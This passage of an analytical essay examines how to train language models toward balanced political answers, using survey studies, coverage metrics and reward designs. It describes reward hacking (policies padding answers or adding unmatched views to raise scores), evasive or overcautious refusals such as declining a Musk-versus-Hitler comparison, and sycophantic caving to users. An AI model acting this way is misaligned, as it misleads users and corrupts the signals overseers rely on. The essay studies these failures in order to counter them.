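| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
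| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

The two-sided answer had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other type of answer had it on more than three. In the fairest comparison, with default answers from the same model (GPT-5.4), the two-sided format raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by 0.03.

Choosing the efficient answer with the highest minimum instead of the smallest gap made almost no difference. The two-sided answer again came first on 12 issues, and the only net change was that Claude's default answer came first on one more issue and Gemini's on one fewer. A developer who used the worst-off rule to choose among these eight types would therefore usually have picked an answer that gave both sides' reasons.

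Grok's default answers had nearly equal approval from the two sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues another type of answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one. The balance also came partly from averaging across issues, because Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Each side's average approval of Grok over all issues was at least 0.60, but the lower of the two scores on each issue averaged 0.56. A policy-level minimum would not show this difference.

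Every issue had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. Emotionally or politically charged prompts lowered approval, especially for default answers. A developer who tested a model only on neutral survey questions would therefore probably overestimate how well it did.

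The participants came from an online panel with quotas for political affiliation, were mostly women, and had an average age of 40. Comparing the two sides' scores also assumes that both sides use the scale the same way. If conservatives distrusted AI so much that they rated every answer 0.3 lower, the two-sided answer would average 0.38 and 0.69, and the one arguing the conservative side would average 0.44 and 0.48. The one-sided answer would then have both the smaller gap and the higher minimum. There is little sign of such a difference here, because the two sides' scores are nearly mirror images for the three answers that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write.

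### What balance cost

Both sides gave the two-sided answer 0.06 (about 8%) less approval than the answer arguing their own case. But on six of the 20 issues, liberals gave their highest rating to a default or two-sided answer rather than the one arguing their side, and conservatives did so on three.

The loss was much larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing the other side included. One participant responded to a two-sided answer on school vouchers by writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period", and denied that the question had two sides.

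The word limit might partly explain why the two-sided answers lost. The researchers limited all answers to about 150 words and removed bold type and headings, so that two-sided answers wouldn't win by being longer or better formatted. But if the opening and closing took 25 words each, each side's case had only 50 words, a third of the length of a one-sided answer. Readers may have marked the two-sided answer down both because it included their opponents' case and because it made their own badly.

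The survey didn't include a 50-word answer for one side, which would have separated these two causes. The researchers' regression accounts for the issue, the participant's demographics and how charged the prompt was, but not for length. The survey therefore can't show whether a 300-word answer with a proper argument for each side would have won more approval or just tired its readers. Stray and colleagues mention that such an answer might tire readers when they contrast their standard with OvertonScore, a coverage measure that always improves as an answer adds viewpoints.

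### Would an evasive answer have won?

The survey shows that two-sided answers can win more approval across groups than one-sided or default answers, the only alternatives it tested. A vague answer might have scored higher than all three.

The ratings allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a side's approval of an answer consists of a base score, plus a gain if the answer includes that side's case, minus a loss if it includes the other side's. For conservatives, the averages give:

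own side's case only: base + gain = 0.74

other side's case only: base − loss = 0.47

both cases: base + gain − loss = 0.68

The gain is then 0.21, the loss is 0.06 and the base is 0.53. For liberals, the gain is also 0.21 and the loss 0.06, and the base is 0.54. The base is the predicted score of an answer that makes neither side's case. It is barely above the neutral point of 0.5 and well below the score either side gave the two-sided answer. On a typical issue, readers seem to value seeing their own case more than three times as much as they mind seeing their opponents', so an answer that makes both cases would win more approval than one that makes neither.

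Abortion could be an exception. If conservatives' approval of the answer arguing their side was close to their average of 0.74, a 26% drop is a loss of about 0.19, nearly as large as the typical gain of 0.21. They might then approve of an evasive answer about as much as a two-sided one. The estimate also assumes that the gains and losses add up, and that evasive answers have no appeal of their own, such as a courteous tone.

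Participants' written comments suggest that tone matters. The researchers used a language model to sort the reasons people gave for rating an answer very high or very low. Among highly rated answers, readers praised a respectful, neutral tone in 88% of two-sided answers and 75% of default ones. They praised two-sided answers less often than default ones for expressing their own viewpoint well (16% against 25%), and mentioned factual accuracy less often (13% against 24%). Part of the two-sided answers' success may therefore come from politeness and visibly balanced treatment of both sides, which an evasive answer could imitate.

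Readers also complained about blandness. These are the percentages of very low ratings in which they gave each reason:

| Complaint | Default | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |

Only 4% of ratings of two-sided answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers. Complaints that a two-sided answer was generic therefore accompanied under 1% of all ratings of two-sided answers, and complaints about false balance about 0.4%. But the researchers analysed comments only from people with strong reactions, which excluded the 54% of ratings of two-sided answers that were neither very low nor very high. A reader who finds an answer bland is more likely to give it a middling rating than a very low one.

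Which statement readers are asked to rate also matters more for evasive answers than for the ones in the survey. Stray originally proposed asking whether an answer fairly included the reader's view, but the main results of the 2026 study use general approval. Stray and colleagues found that ratings of the different statements correlated strongly and led to similar conclusions, though none of the answers was designed to separate approval from inclusion. A vague answer could separate them, because a reader might approve of its tone but disagree that it included their view.

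Other research is more informative about refusals than about vague answers. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues count both refusal and avoidance as ways to approximate neutrality. In their example of avoidance, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies with the ages of the children who attend them. They rate both methods as fair to all viewpoints but expect them to frustrate users. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety restrictions, direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The requests were not political, but the result suggests that readers would react worse to an open refusal to discuss abortion than to a reply that seemed to engage with the question but gave neither side's reasons.

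The researchers fixed the format that the survey tested in advance, and they did not train any model on the scores. A policy trained on predicted approval could produce many kinds of text outside the eight types, including vague ones, and its reward model might score them wrongly because no participant had rated anything similar.

### Why an answer without slant may win little approval

One study measured perceived political slant, which sounds similar to approval across opposing sides but can favour different answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Andrew Hall of Stanford and two other political scientists put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people in the United States then judged whether the answers were slanted and in which direction. On 18 of the questions, they perceived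 nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven companies.

Slant is the degree to which an answer favors one side, while approval is how much people like it. An answer that both sides rate 0.2 for approval is as balanced as one they both rate 0.7. Stray and colleagues give refusal as an example of an answer that may have no slant but still fall short of maximum approval. Training a model only to remove slant would therefore allow evasive answers, whereas training it for maximum equal approval would allow them only if readers like them.

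The Stanford researchers also prompted models to be neutral. People found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust and use the models. A neutral answer from a Google model on whether to abolish the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. The neutral answers also used more words like "careful", "complex" and "balance", so readers might have responded to the arguments, the cautious wording or both. Since an evasive answer can use the same words without giving any arguments, the experiment doesn't show which kind of neutrality people wanted.

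In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents in a Stanford study all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. This seems to conflict with PARETO, where both sides usually preferred an answer that argued their own case. But the one-sided answers in PARETO were deliberate advocacy, while the Stanford study tested models' usual answers, and the two surveys asked different questions. People may also be slower to notice a slant they agree with, so some of the answers they called neutral may have leaned their way.

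In the Stanford work, Hall also found that language models' judgements of slant often differed from people's, and he told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Models have improved since then, and a reward model fitted to people's ratings should do better than one that wasn't, but a developer who wanted to replace surveys with a reward model would still have to check its predictions against each side's ratings.

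### Approval, accuracy and fairness

An obvious objection to this method is that people can approve of false answers. *AI's Political Architecture* recalls how, in February 2024, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Few readers on any side would have approved of that answer, so requiring equal approval would probably have ruled it out. This requirement is a weaker safeguard against popular falsehoods. If half the public believed a false claim about vaccines, an answer that plainly corrected it might lose their approval, while one that treated the question as unsettled could do better with them.

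Stray and colleagues reply first that they chose disputes about values. For example, they asked whether people favoured carbon taxes, not whether the climate was changing. They add that most political disputes mix values and facts, because people disagree about which sources to trust and how to interpret the facts.

Their second reply is that opposing sides will check each other. If an answer contains a misleading argument for legal abortion, opponents should notice and disapprove, and supporters should disapprove if the argument is weak. They expect the most approved answer to contain the strongest fair arguments for each side, but describe this as a hypothesis for future work.

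One difficulty is the *hostile media effect*, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Of the very low ratings given to two-sided answers, 45% came with a complaint that the answer was one-sided or unbalanced, although its two main paragraphs were the same length. Opponents may therefore rate an answer down for a sound argument as readily as for a misleading one. If strengthening both sides' arguments loses more approval from opponents than it gains from supporters, a developer can raise both sides' approval by weakening both arguments. The resulting answer would give each side's reasons but make neither case well. The survey didn't vary the strength of the arguments, so it can't show how often this would happen.

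The check also fails when neither side has a reason to object. Both sides might believe the same false statistic, or overlook an error that harms only people outside the dispute.

Approval also does not guarantee fairness. In the PARETO ratings, agreement that an answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average when people read a two-sided answer instead of one arguing only their own side. Readers hardly noticed or minded that their opponents' case was missing. Maximum equal approval penalizes a one-sided answer mainly through the other side's low rating, so a group that designers leave out of the survey does not have this protection.

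Stray accepts that designers have to decide who counts as a side, and suggests including positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. Stray uses the shape of the earth as a test case. A chatbot shouldn't hedge such a well-supported fact for everybody, but if the user believes the earth is flat, it should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the user finds the arguments against it more convincing. Stray would include such positions out of respect for the people who hold them, without treating all positions as equally sound. Stray also warns that someone could manipulate the system by making a fringe view look popular.

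The 2026 paper suggests a rule for finding the sides automatically. If designers want k sides in a population of n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar views should get representation. With four sides, a like-minded quarter of the population would qualify. The researchers would still exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, no matter how many people held them.

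Others would rely on experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that people without specialist knowledge can't reliably judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. They work with Forum AI, a company that turns experts' standards into automated judges. For political answers, the standards depend on the type of question. If a user asks for the case for one side, a neutral answer makes that case rather than refusing. If a user asks what society should do, the answer should be balanced. An answer fails if it presents well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals, even if readers like it.

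Two experts who applied these standards separately to about 160 answers agreed fairly well on which were neutral (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on which way the other answers leaned (0.65, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.67). Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might set different standards. Expert review could catch a falsehood that both sides had approved, but it can't show whether either side would recognise its own view in the answer.

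## Rewarding coverage and penalising evasion

Training a policy on the scores of group reward models also trains it on their mistakes. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) describes the usual pattern, called over-optimisation, in which the score stops tracking what people prefer once it passes a certain point. One of its most common forms is excessive length, because reward models tend to favour longer answers. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model overrated a certain pattern, and the policy kept producing it until training collapsed.

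### Features that every group's model likes

Using several group reward models gives some protection against an error in one of them, but none against an error they share. In the earlier invented abortion scores, both groups give the evasive answer 0.5, while supporters of legal abortion give the two-sided answer 0.7 and opponents give it 0.45. If only the supporters' model overrates hedging by 0.1, the evasive answer scores 0.6 and 0.5, and the two-sided answer still has the higher average and geometric mean. If both models overrate hedging by 0.1, the evasive answer scores 0.6 with each group and wins under the average, the geometric mean and the minimum.

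Shared errors are likely when the group models start from the same pretrained model, as in MaxMin-RLHF, or share a layer, as in SharedRep-RLHF. Preferences that the groups really share, such as the preference for a respectful tone in the PARETO survey, have a similar effect.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes Gao and colleagues' test for this problem. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, then train the policy on the smaller model and check whether the gold score falls while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

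One partial remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained to predict the same preferences. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared standard training with two kinds of ensemble, one made of three separate reward models and the other a single model with three output layers. The single model needs less compute and did about as well as the three separate ones by the gold score. But Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, cited in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

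Disagreement within an ensemble is a sign of error, but developers may want to preserve it between group reward models. A developer could still adapt Gao and colleagues' test by giving each group its own gold model. The developer would also need to check what the answers say, because a gold model fitted to people who like vague answers would also give those answers high scores.

Length and repetition can also make two aims look more opposed than they are. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models on weighted combinations of helpfulness and a second quality, such as honesty or truthfulness. In data scored by GPT-4, the more helpful answer scored lower on the second quality in only 16% to 19% of pairs. Yet the trained models did worse on the second quality than the model they started from, whatever the weights. A developer might have concluded from this that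 helpfulness and truthfulness conflict.

But some of these models produced about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with controls on repetition, the answers were 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The controls hardly affected scores for models trained on data that people had scored.

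The experiment studied qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, and it did not establish the cause. The new answers differed in wording and content as well as length, so they may really have been better. Still, a developer who sees opponents' scores fall during training could blame political disagreement when the drop is partly due to repetitive text.

### Counting the people who feel represented

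Developers who want coverage have to measure it separately from approval. The most direct method comes from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their OvertonScore is the share of opinion clusters whose members feel that an answer represents them, averaged over questions:

coverage of an answer = clusters that feel represented / all clusters

They recruited 1,208 people to match the United States population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political ones from the Stanford slant study and 45 were about everyday values, such as "Is piracy theft?" Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated answers from eight language models. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective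 represented in this response?"

The researchers grouped participants into clusters by their votes, using a method adapted from Polis. A cluster counts as represented if its members' average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The clusters seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since members approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from others.

Participants fell into six clusters on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, people who wanted stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (about 5%), so its coverage was 0.33. Weighting each cluster by its size raises that score to 0.66. The other seven models represented none of the clusters.

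The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 overall. An answer that represented exactly one cluster on every question would have scored 0.17, while counting every cluster that at least one of the eight models represented gives 0.69. On the weighted version, representing only the largest cluster on every question would have scored 0.52. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to do better, so the others evidently missed the most common view fairly often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large clusters may also vary more, because people who hold the same view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

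The unweighted score gives small clusters a lot of influence. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions had 9.6 clusters on average. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented one of four clusters, which gave it a coverage of 0.25. Its weighted coverage was only 0.017, which corresponds to a single person. A policy trained on the unweighted score would get the same reward for satisfying that person as for satisfying the majority.

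Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with perceived slant, using the seven models and 15 questions that their study shared with the Stanford study. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. They explain that a model can look neutral by giving one centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views, which is close to what an evasive answer does. But with only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The result shows that a model can do better on one measure without doing better on the other, but it doesn't show that improving one usually harms the other.

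Surveying people after every training run would be too slow, so the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute on the political questions. It received a participant's written view and their ratings of seven answers, and predicted their rating of the eighth. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings. When the researchers replaced the human ratings with predictions for one model at a time, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking.

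That may be good enough to shortlist models for a human study, as the researchers propose, but it is riskier as a training reward. The judge gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings, which raised it from seventh place to second. If Claude's answers had some feature that the judge overrated, a policy trained on the judge's scores would learn to produce more of it.

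### Mentioning a view and representing it

Automated measures often count a view as covered if an answer mentions it, which gives much higher scores. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted OvertonScore to clinical dilemmas by checking whether a model's explanation discussed the values on each side before recommending a decision. Average coverage was 0.86. The tasks differ too much to compare this directly with 0.35 to 0.41, but an explanation can mention patient autonomy without satisfying anyone who would put autonomy first.

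*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar gap between AI-written book reviews and human ones. When told to write as various personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. According to a summary in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives, which the researchers identified from how reviewers combined topics and judgements. An answer on abortion could likewise mention health, religion and the law without stating what anyone concludes from them.

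Coverage also has nothing to say about views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity:

coverage = real views in the answer / all real views

validity = real views in the answer / all views in the answer

A "real view" here is one that people support or consider defensible. Suppose there are four real views on abortion, namely that it should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, or illegal in all. An answer that presents only the first three has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. Another answer presents all four but adds six invented views, such as that abortion should be legal only in coastal states. Its coverage is 1, but its validity is 0.4 because only four of its ten views are real. A reader of the second answer would have trouble telling which positions matter.

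Wu and Bodhwani add that evaluators should count paraphrases of the same view once. They also note that the same answer can score differently depending on who supplied the list of views. An evasive answer contains no views to check, so its validity is undefined. Validity therefore can't replace coverage as a safeguard against evasion.

### Training for matched perspectives

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses coverage as a training reward. The method, OP-GRPO, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its batch and less likely if it is below. OP-GRPO's reward compares each answer with a list of reference perspectives instead of using group reward models.

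The policy writes its answer in two parts: a list of perspectives, each with a label and an explanation, and then a prose summary for the reader. Only the list counts towards coverage. A small language model, fine-tuned to recognise when two sentences express the same perspective, measures the similarity between listed and reference perspectives. The matching works as follows:

1. Mask words from the question, so that repeating the question doesn't make two perspectives look alike.
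2. Pair a listed perspective with a reference perspective only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70.
3. Remove both from consideration and repeat until no more pairs qualify.

Suppose the references for abortion are bodily autonomy, the life of the fetus and women's health. An answer has two sentences about autonomy, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.80 to that reference. The second also has a similarity of 0.65 to the health reference. If each sentence were matched to its closest reference, both would count. Under the stricter rule, the first is matched to autonomy and the second to health, but 0.65 is too low to count. The answer therefore covers one of the three perspectives.

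The reward has three parts. A response earns 0.3 points for any coverage below 20% and another 0.3 at each of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a maximum of 1.5. It earns up to 0.3 for distinctness, depending on the share of listed perspectives that don't duplicate one another, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. Because the points for coverage stop increasing at 80%, a policy can omit two of ten reference perspectives without losing any coverage points, and those may well be the least familiar ones.

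The researchers first trained small models to imitate 16,000 examples in this format, then applied the reward to 12,000 prompts. To test coverage, they used a separate model to estimate how strongly each answer implied the reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for many perspectives | After OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
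| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 39.2 | not trained |

Small trained models thus beat a much larger model that had only been given instructions. But the small models had trained on lists from the same dataset as the test, so they had also learned what kinds of perspective those lists contain.

Their advantage over GPT-5.4 disappeared on the questions from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, where an AI judge scored GPT-5.4 at 0.44 and the trained Qwen3-8B at 0.43, up from 0.34 with instructions alone. These figures aren't comparable with the OvertonScores above, because the researchers changed the judge's question. They argued that asking whether an answer represents the user favours answers that simply take the user's side, so they instead asked whether it contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's.

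Without the distinctness reward, a 3B model's answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but its coverage ended up no better (53.9, against 54.6 with the reward, on questions with five references). The researchers interpret this as the model padding its answers to collect more matches, which the distinctness reward prevented. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage reduced coverage to 43.7. Removing the one-to-one matching rule had a larger effect on coverage, lowering it to 39.4.

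The formula doesn't penalise perspectives that match no reference. They don't lower coverage, and they don't lower distinctness as long as they differ from one another. In a published example about playing video games when there is no work to do, the question had five reference perspectives and the trained model listed ten, so at least five matched nothing. None was absurd, and they included a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. But if the reference list is the standard, the answer's validity was at most 0.5, and replacing the unmatched perspectives with absurd but distinct ones would have earned the same reward.

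The method also depends on who wrote the references. A language model generated most of them and people reviewed them, and the researchers acknowledge a possible bias towards the values of majority groups. If the references on abortion omitted the religious case against it, the policy would get no reward for including that case. The references are labelled by value, right or duty, not by who holds them, so high coverage doesn't show that either side would recognise its own position.

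### Multiplying balance by helpfulness

Developers can also penalise evasion without a list of views. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to treat matched requests from the left and the right alike. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write an equivalent one of Islam. They point out that a model could become consistent by being equally cautious about everything, or by agreeing with whatever each prompt suggests, and their method tries to prevent both.

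Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad something on the left or right is, and reward direct, substantive help. The other half are open requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. An AI judge then places the policy's answer on a scale between them. It also scores helpfulness separately, and the reward is the product of the two:

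| Answer to an open request | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The judge multiplies the two scores, so a balanced but useless answer earns no points. Adding them would have given that answer 4 points, the same as a strongly slanted but helpful one.

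A fence-sitting answer still earns a third of the maximum reward, more than a strongly slanted one. Phan and colleagues also used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which reinforces answers that score above their batch's average. If a batch contained three strongly slanted answers and one fence-sitting answer, the average reward would be 3.25, and training would make the fence-sitting answer more likely. The method therefore discourages evasion only when the policy sometimes writes something better.

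Training raised the balance score of Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. A different AI judge, GPT-5.5, produced these scores. Three more judges also ranked the trained model first, but no people rated the answers.

Instructions alone didn't achieve both aims. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

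Neither score measures coverage, and the definition of helpfulness may penalise two-sided answers. Phan and colleagues list "presenting both sides without resolution" as a sign of excessive caution. That makes sense if a user has asked for the case against gun control. But if the user has only asked about gun control, a two-sided answer presents both sides without choosing between them, and a judge that treated this as excessive caution would give it the same reward as an evasive answer.

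The balance score has its own weakness, because its midpoint depends on the two slanted answers. If Gemini's right-wing answer were more extreme than its left-wing one, an answer halfway between them would lean right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and caution that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily where a consensus would be.

### Combining the signals

Each of these signals rewards different mistakes:

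| Signal | How an evasive answer does | What else can raise the score wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by each group | Moderately, or well if readers like its tone | Courtesy, length, and falsehoods that both sides believe |
| Coverage | Badly | Long lists, invented views, and views named without their reasons |
| Balance | Well | Two equally poor cases |
| Helpfulness | Badly | A confident answer for one side |

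One reason to use approval and coverage together is that they have different weaknesses. Readers may dislike a padded list even if it matches every reference, and a courteous answer that contains no views will score low on coverage even if readers like it. The rubric in the Agora experiment also scored specificity separately from predicted support.

The following reward is a proposal that combines these ideas, not a method that any of the works above tested:

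R(x, y) = coverage × validity × W

W is the geometric mean of the groups' approval scores, and R is zero if the answer contains no views. With the invented abortion scores and one real view on each side, it gives:

| Answer | Coverage | Validity | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legal abortion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Argues against it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Evasive | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
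| Two-sided | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Two-sided plus three invented views | 1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

If the starting policy gives the first four answers equally often and β is 0.1, the idealised solution used earlier gives the two-sided answer 94% of the time, compared with 50% when the geometric mean is the whole reward. Replacing W with the per-answer minimum would also select the two-sided answer, even though using the minimum as the whole reward selects the evasive one.

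These results depend on measuring coverage correctly. Developers could ask raters in each group whether they approve of an answer and whether it gives their side's reasons fairly, then fit a separate model to each set of ratings and use the second model for the coverage score. Matching answers against a list checks only whether a view appears, so it would be better suited to estimating validity. Both models would still make errors, so developers would need to collect new ratings of the policy's current answers during training and compare them with the models' predictions. They would also need to check whether rising scores came with longer or more hedged text.

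Multiplication also leaves the policy with nothing to learn from when every answer in a batch is evasive, because they all score zero. Developers could avoid this by first training the policy on examples of two-sided answers, much as OP-GRPO does with examples of its own format. They would also have to limit the reward to open questions.

### When the user pushes back

All of these rewards apply to a single answer. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that coverage can disappear once the user replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a two-sided answer on abortion and the user responds that only one side has a serious case. If the chatbot agrees, that user ends up with a one-sided answer, and a user who pushes in the opposite direction ends up with the opposite answer. The chatbot still expresses both views across all its conversations,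 but each user is left with only their own.

Vishwarupe and colleagues trace this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which feedback training can strengthen. They cite an analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who found that a reward model amplifies the tendency if its training data favour agreement. As a remedy, they want chatbots to say when a view is only one of several reasonable ones, to point out conflicts between values, and to change position only for a reason such as new evidence or a new argument, not because the user insists or gets annoyed.

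One paper proposes a score that separates changes in a model's position made for reasons from those made under pressure. It tests the score in a small study of two models, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions and scored low on giving good grounds for the change. The paper presents the study as an illustration and notes that any such score depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a good reason, which people may dispute.

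Group reward models could help here if developers used them to score later replies as well as first answers. A reply that abandoned the case for legal abortion under pressure would please the user who objected, but the reward model for supporters of legal abortion should give it a low score. That model would need ratings from supporters who had read other people's conversations, because if users rated only their own conversations, most raters of such a reply would be people who had asked for the concession.
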